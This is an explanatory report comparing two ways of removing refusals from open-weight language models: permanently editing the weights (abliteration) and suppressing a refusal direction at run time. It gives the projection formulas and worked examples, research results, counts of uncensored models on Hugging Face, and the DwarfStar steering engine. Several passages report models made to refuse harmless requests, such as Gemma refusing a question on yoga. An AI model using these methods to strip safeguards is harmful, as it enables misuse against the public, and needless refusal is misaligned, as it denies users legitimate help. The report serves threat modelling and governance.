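# Removing the safeguards of open-weight AI models: edited weights compared with changes made at run time

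## Open-weight models, trained refusals and the software that runs them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include the language models Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, R1 from DeepSeek and gpt-oss from OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers do not release the training code and data. With the parameters alone, a firm can still adapt the model to its own work, or run it on its own machines and keep sensitive data there.

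Developers commonly train open-weight models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Anyone with a copy of a model can remove these refusals. They can change the parameters and distribute the changed copy, or leave the parameters alone and have the software that runs the model suppress refusals at run time. A user may see the same answers either way, but the two methods leave different traces, and different people can act on them.

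### From prompt to answer

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models OpenAI released in August 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, but gpt-oss-20b is a convenient example because it runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory and newer language models process text in broadly the same way.

The model has 20.9 billion weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a news report from May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The file or set of files that holds the weights is called a checkpoint. This one takes up only 12.8 GiB because OpenAI stores most of the weights at about four bits each. Running the model also requires an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. OpenAI lists vLLM,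 Ollama and llama.cpp among the engines that can run the model, on a person's own computer or a rented one.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house. The engine first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. It looks up each token in a table of weights and gets back a list of 2,880 numbers. Each list then passes through 24 layers. In every layer the engine combines the list with that layer's weights and with information from the earlier tokens, and adds the result to what was there before:

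new list = old list + (what the layer computes from the old list and the earlier tokens)

These lists are the model's activations. A 20-token question produces 20 × 24 × 2,880 of these numbers, or about 1.4 million, counting only the list that leaves each layer.

After the last layer, the engine turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the whole computation until the answer is complete.

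Whether a model refuses can depend on the scores it gives to possible opening words. In a simplified example with only two options, "Sorry" has a score of 3 and "Sure" has a score of 1. The engine raises *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total, so "Sorry" gets a probability of *e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*¹), or 0.88. Lowering the score of "Sorry" to 0 reduces its probability to 0.27. Different weights could cause that change, as could altered activations with the same weights, or a differently worded question.

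The weights are the same for every request, and anyone with the checkpoint file can copy it or compare it with another. Activations are specific to one text and exist only on the machine processing it. The engine normally discards them soon after finishing the answer, unless it has been set to record them.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, which does little to make it refuse requests. Refusals come mostly from later training. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them.

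Much of the material used to train refusals consists of harmful requests, each paired with a written refusal. Two public collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, hold more than 100,000 samples each, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). Their refusals are fairly similar. The same paper attributes this to the need for a refusal to be direct, unambiguous and legally defensible, which leaves few ways to word it.

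Other training has the model write its own answers and rewards the safer ones. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), researchers at Alibaba had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write eight answers to each harmful prompt in the WildJailbreak training set. They ended up with 13,700 training samples for the mode in which the model reasons at length before it replies, and 6,700 for the mode in which it does not. They then tested the model on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and on mathematics, programming and general knowledge to check whether the training had weakened its other abilities.

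Refusal training slightly changes the model's weights. The resulting checkpoint contains no separate refusal module that someone could delete, and nothing in it marks which weights produce refusals. Because the refusal behavior is stored in the weights, every copy of the file includes it.

Some developers also try to limit what the model knows. OpenAI filtered the training text of gpt-oss for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. Like a trained refusal, this safeguard is part of the weights. However, someone who removes the refusals gets access only to what the model learned from the remaining text.

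### Safeguards that stay with the company

A company that runs a model as a service can add further protections that are not part of the checkpoint. It can screen what users send and what the model returns, keep logs, limit the number of requests from one account, and close the account.

DeepSeek's service gives an idea of how much the outer layer can contribute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a check that runs after each turn of a conversation. Software compares the user's message with a list of keywords and sends any match, along with the model's answer, to a second language model, whose output determines whether the service withdraws the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions with this check and without it. The bare model, which is what anyone who downloads R1 gets, gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them, and the filtered service to 8.5%. When DeepSeek added text designed to defeat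 safeguards to the questions, the bare model's rate rose to 85.9% and the service's fell to 4.3%. The developer produced these figures itself, for a model from January 2025, and used another language model as the grader, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

In the same test, the service refused 87.3% of the questions under attack and the bare model only 1.9%, so nearly all the refusals a user would have seen came from the check. The separate guard models in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals such guards account for, either return a fixed refusal or forward the request unchanged. Someone testing a model through a company's website therefore often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the weights.

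A developer can publish a filter alongside its model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, see value in this but say such tools are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. OpenAI says that firms building on gpt-oss will in some settings have to add their own safeguards to match those around OpenAI's products. It called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems.

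### Who controls what

There may be several others between the developer and the person who reads an answer. The table lists seven roles and the limits of each.

| Actor | What it controls | What lies beyond its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, trained refusals, tests before release, licence terms, the decision to publish | Copies that others have already downloaded |
| Editor of weights | Which weights change, and the name and description of the new checkpoint | What others do with the new checkpoint once it is public |
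| Author of an engine | Which operations on activations the engine offers, and its default settings | Which model people load, and what they change in the engine's code if it is open |
| Publisher of a vector file | Which directions the file holds, and for which model | Whether and how anyone applies them |
| Host | Which files stay on its site, who may download them, what information accompanies them | Copies on other sites and on private disks |
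| Operator | The choice of checkpoint, engine and settings, and any filters, logs or user accounts | What a user does with an answer |
| User | The prompts, and what happens to the answers | On someone else's service, everything between the two |

A vector file is a small file that holds directions for an engine to add to a model's activations or remove from them. A host is a site, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, that stores and distributes checkpoints, vector files or code.

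One person or company can fill several of these roles. Somebody who runs a model on a laptop is both operator and user, and may have edited the weights as well. Hugging Face is a host because it stores OpenAI's checkpoints, and it is also the operator for customers who use its service to run them. OpenAI is the developer of gpt-oss but not the operator of the copies that other people run, and it cannot see the prompts sent to those copies.

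Developers lose the most control over a model when they release its weights. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but nothing technical enforces it, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes in a proposed safety checklist. A model's safety properties also do not automatically carry over to the models that others make from it. Hosts keep more practical power because they can take files down. Hugging Face has a content policy, but in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across borders, which makes it harder to say who is accountable when harm results.

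### The permanent edit and the runtime toggle

Both methods draw on the finding that, to a first approximation, a single direction in the space of activations governs refusal. A direction is a pattern across the 2,880 numbers in a list of activations, and it can be strongly present, weakly present or absent. The refusal direction is the pattern associated with the model declining a request.

A permanent edit, often called abliteration, changes the weights to remove the refusal direction and saves the result as a new checkpoint. Anyone who loads that checkpoint gets a model that seldom refuses, without making further changes.

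A runtime toggle is a setting or add-on of the inference engine that suppresses refusals while the model runs and leaves the checkpoint unchanged. It can load its directions from a vector file, and it works only while the engine applies it.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, often by disguising the request. It changes only the input, unlike edited weights or changes made to the model at run time. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that some methods need the weights to find an effective wording, but the finished prompt is still only text, so it can also work on closed models. According to developers' own figures up to mid-2025, collected by Bengio and colleagues, attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. The operator of a service can at least log such a prompt, block it and train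 the next model against it.

Further training on harmful examples is closer to the permanent edit, since it also changes the weights and produces a new checkpoint. The person doing it collects harmful requests with compliant answers and gradually adjusts the weights until the model imitates them. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defences against the permanent edit, describes that edit as a single calculation. Further training can also teach a model new things, or restore knowledge that the developer had tried to erase. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which training on seemingly harmless data weakened refusals, so a checkpoint that has lost its refusals is not proof that anybody meant to remove them.

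Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid interface, and Casper and colleagues cite several papers that got past safeguards this way. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case for further training when they treat changes to weights and to internal states as threats to open-weight models alone. These customers never handle the weights or activations directly, however, so they cannot make the permanent edit or use the runtime toggle.

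Anyone judging the risk from these two methods will want to ask the same five questions about each. Which of the seven actors, if any, can undo the change? Can anyone detect it, including a host that sees only files or a user who sees only answers? Can an investigator trace it to its source? *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models, among other research, on the grounds that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public. The fourth question is what a developer should conclude before releasing a model that others can alter by either method. The fifth is how far a court or regulator can attribute a misuse to the person who removed the refusals, the person who supplied the means, or the person who typed the request.

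## Why an edit to the weights and a change at run time can be the same operation

The claim that one direction governs refusal dates from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they estimated a single refusal direction from its activations, then tested the effects of removing that direction and of adding more of it.

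### Taking the direction away and adding it

The removal test gave the models 100 harmful requests. They normally refused nearly all of them, but rarely refused once the direction was removed from their activations. Llama 3 8B used a stock refusal phrase in 95% of its answers before the change and in 1% afterwards. Counting these phrases is a crude measure, because a model can avoid a harmful answer without using one. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model replied that it is round. Arditi and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether each answer was safe, and for Llama 3 8B the share of safe answers fell from 97% to 15%.

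For the addition test, the researchers added the direction to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The tests suggest that refusal in these models depends on the direction, and that the direction alone can produce a refusal. They don't show what the direction represents. The researchers wrote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post that preceded the paper, that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that people could interpret. The researchers were also unsure whether later models would behave the same way.

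An altered model can still refuse for other reasons, such as a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Llama 2 came with a long one that told the model to avoid harmful content. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without this prompt and 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model no longer refused on its own but still followed instructions, including an instruction to be safe. Anyone who runs the model can delete the system prompt, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk.

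Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the differences were too small to tell from noise. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. The researchers point out that TruthfulQA asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, subjects on which a model with safeguards would naturally answer differently from one without them.

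Later work tested a wider range of behaviour and found larger side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in three small models and then measured their bias, honesty, political leaning and moral judgement, among other things. Scores on everyday moral questions often changed, by as much as 26%. The early impression that refusals can be removed with almost no side effects seems partly due to the choice of tests.

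### The same subtraction in two places

An inference engine can remove the refusal direction from a list of activations *x* with one line of arithmetic:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Here *r* is the refusal direction, a list with as many entries as *x*, scaled to have length 1. To get r·x, the engine multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. This number is the amount of the refusal direction in *x*, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount, an operation called a projection.

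An example with lists of two numbers shows this. Let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let x = (5, 0). Then r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3r = (1.8, 2.4) from x gives x' = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

A runtime toggle of this kind repeats the subtraction for every token, all the way through the model. The permanent edit performs it once, on the weights. Most weights belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list into another. For a matrix *W* the edit is:

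W' = W − r(rᵀW)

The term rᵀW gives the amount of the refusal direction in each column of *W*, and the formula removes that amount from the column.

Suppose the list (5, 0) came from multiplying the matrix W = [[5, 0], [0, 1]] by the input (1, 0). The columns of *W* are (5, 0) and (0, 1), and they contain 3 and 0.8 of the refusal direction. Taking these amounts out gives:

W' = [[3.2, −0.48], [−2.4, 0.36]]

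Multiplying W' by (1, 0) gives (3.2, −2.4), the same list as before. For the input (0, 1), both methods give (−0.48, 0.36). Every other input is a weighted sum of these two, so the methods agree on all of them.

A real model has many matrices that add their output to the running list of activations, which researchers call the residual stream. Suppose that at some point the stream *x* contains nothing of the refusal direction, so that r·x = 0. The next matrix receives an input *t* and adds *Wt*. The toggle then removes the refusal direction from the sum:

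x + Wt − r(r·(x + Wt)) = x + Wt − r(rᵀWt) = x + W't

The r·x term is zero, so what remains is exactly what the edited matrix would have added. The new stream again has no component along the refusal direction, so the same reasoning applies to every later matrix. The stream must also start with no component along that direction, so the edit must include the table in which the engine looks up each token. It must also include any biases, which are fixed numbers that some models add after multiplying by a matrix.

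The two methods therefore produce the same activations at every step, apart from rounding. Arditi and colleagues relied on this when they applied their run-time results to edited models without repeating the removal test. A developer can likewise use one test to learn how its model would behave under either method. The edited weights also need no extra computation at run time, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out in its own version of the derivation.

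### Changes that do not carry over

The proof requires editing every matrix that adds to the stream. In the toy example, suppose the next matrix is unedited and adds (0, 1). The stream becomes (3.2, −1.4), which has a component of 0.8 along the refusal direction. A toggle acting at every step would have removed that component, leaving (2.72, −2.04). A partly edited model may still refuse less often, but results from the full toggle no longer apply to it exactly.

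The mismatch can also arise because many changes at run time are not full projections. Siu and colleagues compare five published methods of activation steering, which means altering activations while a model runs. Only one applies the plain projection throughout the model. Another combines a projection with a shift at a single layer, and the other three add a vector.

Adding a vector changes every list by the same amount, however much of the refusal direction the list contains. Subtracting 3*r* from (5, 0) gives (3.2, −2.4), just as the projection did. But (0, 1) contained only 0.8 of the refusal direction, and subtracting 3*r* turns it into (−1.8, −1.4), which contains −2.2. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar effect in real models. Subtracting a vector suppressed refusals about as well as projection, but it pushed the activations for harmless requests far from their usual range. For Llama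 3 8B, the model's error in predicting its own normal answers rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with projection and to 0.441 with subtraction.

A checkpoint can store the addition of a constant vector as a bias, because a bias adds the same vector to every list of activations and is saved along with the model's matrices. No change to a matrix alone can do this, so if the model has no bias at the right place, someone would have to add one. Sources disagree about whether a checkpoint can hold such a change, though mostly over wording. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* states that the weights cannot absorb a constant vector. Arditi and colleagues write that one can subtract it from a bias, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) also treats a steering vector as an adjustment to a bias.

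More elaborate changes can sometimes move into the weights too, even when their effect depends on the input. *WAQS* (2026) describes one such form of steering, which reduces to multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. The plain projection also depends on the input, since it removes more from a list that contains more of the refusal direction.

A change that switches on for some requests and stays off for others is different. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built one in order to add refusals. Their formula, slightly simplified, is:

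h' = h + f·α·v

The list *h* holds the activations, *v* is a direction that causes the model to refuse, and α sets its strength. The engine compares *h* with another direction that represents a subject, such as hate speech, and sets the switch *f* to 1 if the match passes a threshold and to 0 otherwise. An operator can combine such conditions into rules, for example to refuse everything that is not about legal advice.

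Lee and colleagues tested the switch on seven models without changing any weights. The models refused more harmful requests, while their refusals of harmless ones stayed largely unchanged. Without the switch, the same vector made the models refuse both. Reversing the comparison made the rule apply to exactly the requests it had previously left alone.

No fixed matrix can reproduce a switch like this. For example, a rule that acts only on lists pointing almost exactly along (1, 0) changes (5, 0) but leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1) unchanged. Since (5, 0) equals 5 × (1, 1) − 5 × (0, 1), any matrix that leaves those two lists unchanged must also leave (5, 0) unchanged. Adding a bias does not help, because the rule also leaves (0, 2) unchanged, and a matrix with a bias can leave both (0, 1) and (0, 2) unchanged only if the bias is zero.

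The same limit applies to a toggle that works only at certain stages of an answer. Once a condition is met, Lee and colleagues' engine keeps adding the vector for all later tokens, whereas an edited matrix acts the same way on every token. Other weights could produce selective behaviour, as ordinary refusal training does, but reaching them takes further training, and the result only resembles the toggle. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a general link between changes to weights and changes to activations, but it is an approximation for small changes and may fail for large ones.

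### When refusal has more than one direction

Several later studies question whether refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families for other directions that control refusal and found whole regions of them. In every model they tested, they found up to five perpendicular directions such that any positive mixture of them also affected refusal. Some pairs of directions were also independent, meaning that removing one barely changed how strongly the other appeared in the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together suppressed more refusals than removing any one of them.

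Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of request that models refuse, including hate speech, professional advice, questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions differed considerably, but adding any one of them had much the same effect of making the model refuse more of everything. The manner of the refusal depended on which direction was added. For example, one led the model to stress that it was not human, and another led it to give disclaimers about professional advice.

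Removal gave less uniform results. Across the three models, most of the 11 directions, when removed, turned fewer than a quarter of the refusals into answers. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 69.5% to 87.1% of them into answers. Removing one direction can therefore still prevent most refusals, if that direction captures what the different kinds have in common. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones.

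Models that reason before they answer are harder to alter cleanly. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four of them, including gpt-oss-20b. The decision to refuse can form during the chain of thought, and in one model it sometimes depended on the opening sentence of the reasoning. Removing a refusal direction made all four comply more often, but the method worked less reliably than in the older chat models. On 24 requests that all four normally refuse, average compliance afterwards ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the direction. Scores on most of the harmless reasoning tests also got worse, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value.

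These findings weaken the claim about a single direction, but they leave the algebra alone. To remove two perpendicular directions, the engine subtracts both:

x' = x − r₁(r₁·x) − r₂(r₂·x)

Applying the same two subtractions to every matrix produces the equivalent permanent edit. If removing a direction works poorly or damages a model's reasoning, it does so equally with either method. A developer could make both methods harder by training the model to spread refusal over many directions.

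### What differs when the behaviour is the same

Yamaguchi and colleagues used the two forms interchangeably in their experiments, but noted that while "mathematically identical in effect, these two formulations correspond to different threat models". A threat model describes who might attack a system, with what access and by what means. The paper does not develop the point, but a simple comparison can test it.

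Suppose Ana runs an edited checkpoint on her laptop, and Ben runs the original checkpoint on an identical laptop with a full runtime toggle that uses the same direction. If they type the same question and their engines draw the same random numbers, they get the same answer, unless rounding changes the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The answers are equally harmful, and both models have lost the same other abilities. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which laptop produced which.

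Ana's and Ben's models have the same activations as well as the same answers, so even an expert who recorded the residual stream on both laptops would find no difference. This matters because two models can reach the same answer by different computations, as Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) warn in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. In the two cases they examined, the steering vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the change that occurs naturally in the activations.

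The files do differ. If Ana gives her checkpoint to a friend, the friend gets a model without the refusals and may not know that anyone has changed it. If Ben shares only his checkpoint, his friend gets a model that refuses as normal. To remove the refusals, that friend would also need the vector file, an engine that can apply it, and a reason to turn it on.

Ben can restore the refusals by switching the toggle off, but Ana cannot restore them from her file alone, because many different original matrices lead to the same edited one. Ben could also use one loaded copy of the model to run a service in which only some customers get refusals, while Ana would need a second checkpoint for that. Further training could put the refusal direction back into Ana's matrices, whereas Ben's toggle would keep subtracting it.

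Similarly, an intruder on a company's server who could replace the checkpoint but not alter the running software could use only the permanent edit. An intruder who could alter the running software but not overwrite a protected checkpoint could use only the toggle, which the company would not detect by verifying its model files. That check would detect the permanent edit.

The remark about threat models therefore holds even when the two methods give identical answers. They still differ in who has to act, what access that person needs, and what they can pass on. With a conditional toggle, the behaviour can differ too. An operator could suppress refusals on one subject only, and a test that left out that subject would show the model refusing as its developer intended.

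## What is distributed: edited models, engines and vector files

Researchers know much more about permanent edits than about runtime toggles, because people publish edited checkpoints on open sites, with names, tags and download counts that anyone can collect. A toggle needs an engine and a vector file, which may come from different people or never leave one person's computer. Some companies run edited models on their own machines and sell access, so the customer receives no files.

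### Edited checkpoints

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) is the most detailed study of how such models behave. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for text-generating models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories in 1,303 accounts. A repository is a folder of model files, and most hold one model.

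Testing all of them would have taken too much computing, so a script selected 20, favouring large and recent models from each family. Sokhansanj gave these and five unmodified models the same 50 unsafe prompts, on topics including fraud, disinformation and breaches of European and Chinese rules. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. All but three were plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, its grades matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

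On average, the unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the prompts, and the modified models with 80.0%. For harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones. About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so most of the models still worked.

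The difference of about 61 percentage points does not compare each modified model with its original, because the five unmodified models cannot include the original of each of the 20. One of the five, a small model derived from DeepSeek R1, complied with 39% of the prompts, and the other four averaged about 14%. The 20 modified models had lost their refusals in different ways, including the permanent edit, further training and merging with other models. The 80.0% is therefore a fair guide to how often a downloaded model with one of these labels will comply, but it doesn't measure the effect of the permanent edit alone.

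The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. The paper's abstract gives 60.6% as the share of the top 5% of providers, about 65 accounts, but the results section shows that it is the share of the top five accounts.

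Nobody can work out from download counts how many people use these models. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a fresh machine each week may download the same model each time. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, warns that the totals also mix downloads by people with automated calls from software. Removing the most-downloaded 1% of models barely changed the study's main results, so download counts may still be useful for comparing models.

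### What the counts include

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Part of this increase reflects how new the method was in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction. Editing models has also become easier. The security company 10a Labs estimates in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that people published about 89 newly modified models a month in the 22 months before an automated editing tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026, so it probably explains much of the increase.

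10a Labs searched Hugging Face with a longer list of terms than Sokhansanj used, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 repositories. GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30.3% as false positives, leaving 12,360.

The false positives show that keywords can be unreliable. Sokhansanj's list included "roleplay", which also describes models made to play fictional characters, and the study kept doubtful cases. If 30.3% of its 8,608 repositories were also irrelevant, the count would fall by about 2,600. The real share could be higher or lower, because the two searches used different terms. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its own total may also contain many mistakes.

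Only 3,471 of the 12,360 repositories held newly modified models. Another 8,164 held copies that someone had compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers, and the other 725 held merged models and harmful datasets. There were 2.4 copies for each original, so a count of repositories includes each modified model more than three times on average.

The published totals therefore measure different things:

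| Source | Period or date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories left after GPT-5 removed false positives | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original modified models among those repositories | 3,471 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
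| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with at least one of three tags | More than 6,500 |

NPR counted one label and Stokel-Walker counted three, so their figures are not directly comparable. They do not justify concluding that the number of such models halved between March and July 2026, or that it rose by 500 in the two months between the last two rows. NPR's comparison with 2024 is better evidence of growth because it uses the same label for both years.

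Every count also misses some models, because an editor can give a checkpoint an ordinary name and no tag that reveals the edit. 10a Labs did not cover private repositories or other hosts, such as the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. Counts by model family also depend on labels. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, identifies derivatives by a tag that names the parent model. 10a Labs could not establish the parent of 6.3% of its entries.

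Modified models are a tiny part of what Hugging Face hosts. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own figures, the site had more than 3 million public models by December 2026. Stokel-Walker's 6,500 modified models would be about 0.2% of them. The percentage is a poor measure of the risk, because a single capable model that is easy to find could serve everyone who wants one.

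### From editors to users

The people who modify models are mostly different from those who make them convenient to use. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published originals and 1,011 that had published copies, but only 24% of the accounts with originals had also published copies. Most accounts with originals (61%) had published just one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing about half of all copies. Some of these accounts convert thousands of models of every kind, partly at users' request. Modified models made up only 6% of one account's output.

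Compressed copies matter because many users lack the hardware to run the original. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's collection was 8.1 billion weights, and the most common storage size was 15.8 GB, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. More than half of the repositories contained files in the llama.cpp engine's format, which is designed for ordinary computers. Repositories labelled as compressed accounted for only 10.1% of the recorded downloads, so these figures do not show that most users choose a compressed version.

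Programmers also build modified models into other software. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The applications ranged from chatbots to document tools. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, an engine with its own library of models, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of modified models was used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama users could install it with one command.

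The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the automated editing tool appeared. 10a Labs concludes that application growth depends more on how easily programmers can install a model than on how many models exist. The timing supports this, although open-weight models were also becoming more capable at the time. If the conclusion is right, the few models that popular engines offer by default are a better guide to use than a total such as 6,000.

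### Access without a download

Companies can also run an edited model and charge for access. This was rare in October 2025. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. By 2026, 10a Labs was describing a commercial service that had commissioned a modified Mistral model from an independent developer and sold access to it. The model's checkpoint was also public, and other accounts made 73 copies of it.

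A start-up in Palo Alto built its business around such models. On 31 August 2026 it launched a service based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) that the start-up removed the model's refusals by "orthogonalization", another name for the permanent edit. It advertised the result for offensive cybersecurity and for testing other AI systems, tasks that it said other models refuse.

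Customers of this service receive neither the weights nor an engine. The start-up both edits the weights and runs the service, so it can log requests, filter answers and close accounts. A hosted service also lets people use models that are too large for their own machines.

A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models would not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Customers using the hosted models cannot tell whether these limits come from the weights or from a filter, or whether the company has replaced its edited checkpoint with the original and a runtime toggle. Only the operator and others with access to its systems can see which method is in use.

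The company also says that the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged. But it is selling the product, and the side effects that Siu and colleagues measured in three smaller models are a reason to doubt the claim. Demand for the product is more plausible, since Wright notes that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had complained about refusals of harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity.

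Critics objected to the sale itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor, predicted a grey market of companies offering well-known models without their safeguards. In this case, a regulator could at least question an identifiable company, which is often impossible when an anonymous account publishes a checkpoint.

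### An engine with steering built in

Several programs can alter activations as a runtime toggle requires. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a general steering system built on vLLM, with one module for making vectors and another for applying them. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system for models split across several processors. It adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. Neither system is specific to refusals.

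DwarfStar, an engine released in May 2026, brought steering to people who run models at home. Antirez, a programmer known for the database Redis, built it in about a week with the help of GPT-5.5. He designed it to run one model at a time as well as possible on a powerful personal computer. The first model it ran was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which needs 96 or 128 GB of memory. In a post shortly after the release, antirez wrote that he had not expected the engine to become so popular, and that steering let him use a model "with more freedom".

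In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, published eight days after the release, the software engineer Goedecke described the public version's steering as rudimentary. The example supplied with the engine made answers longer or shorter, which a user could also do by asking. Goedecke expected prompts to be the better choice for most other uses of steering too. After readers responded, he added a note that steering can also change behaviour that prompts cannot, most notably refusals.

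One of those readers, antirez, said in the public discussion that he had used DwarfStar to remove refusals from DeepSeek V4 Flash completely. He said that the example data were only a toy, unlike the steering feature itself. He had not published his vector file and was unsure whether withholding it was right, since people who could assemble suitable data and follow the documentation could already make their own. He was less certain about people who would simply copy and paste, though he thought it might be good for them to have access too.

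The author bases his claim of complete removal on his own experience with one model. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction worked less reliably in models that reason before answering, so a published test might have given a more mixed result. But he would have faced the same decision with a file that removed most refusals rather than all of them.

### The feature, the file and the data

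The episode shows that the steering feature, the vector file and the data for making such a file are separate things, although people often discuss them as one. A programmer can publish any of them and withhold the others.

The steering feature is general-purpose. DwarfStar's example used it to control the length of answers, and Lee and colleagues used steering to make models refuse more. The engine's code contains operations on activations and doesn't indicate which behaviour a user will change. Because antirez published the feature with good documentation, skilled users can use it to suppress refusals, but he did not give everyone a model with refusals already removed.

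A vector file holds directions for a particular model and will usually not work on an unrelated one. Someone who receives a file that suppresses refusals does not need the skill that antirez mentioned, because the person who made the file has already done the work that requires it.

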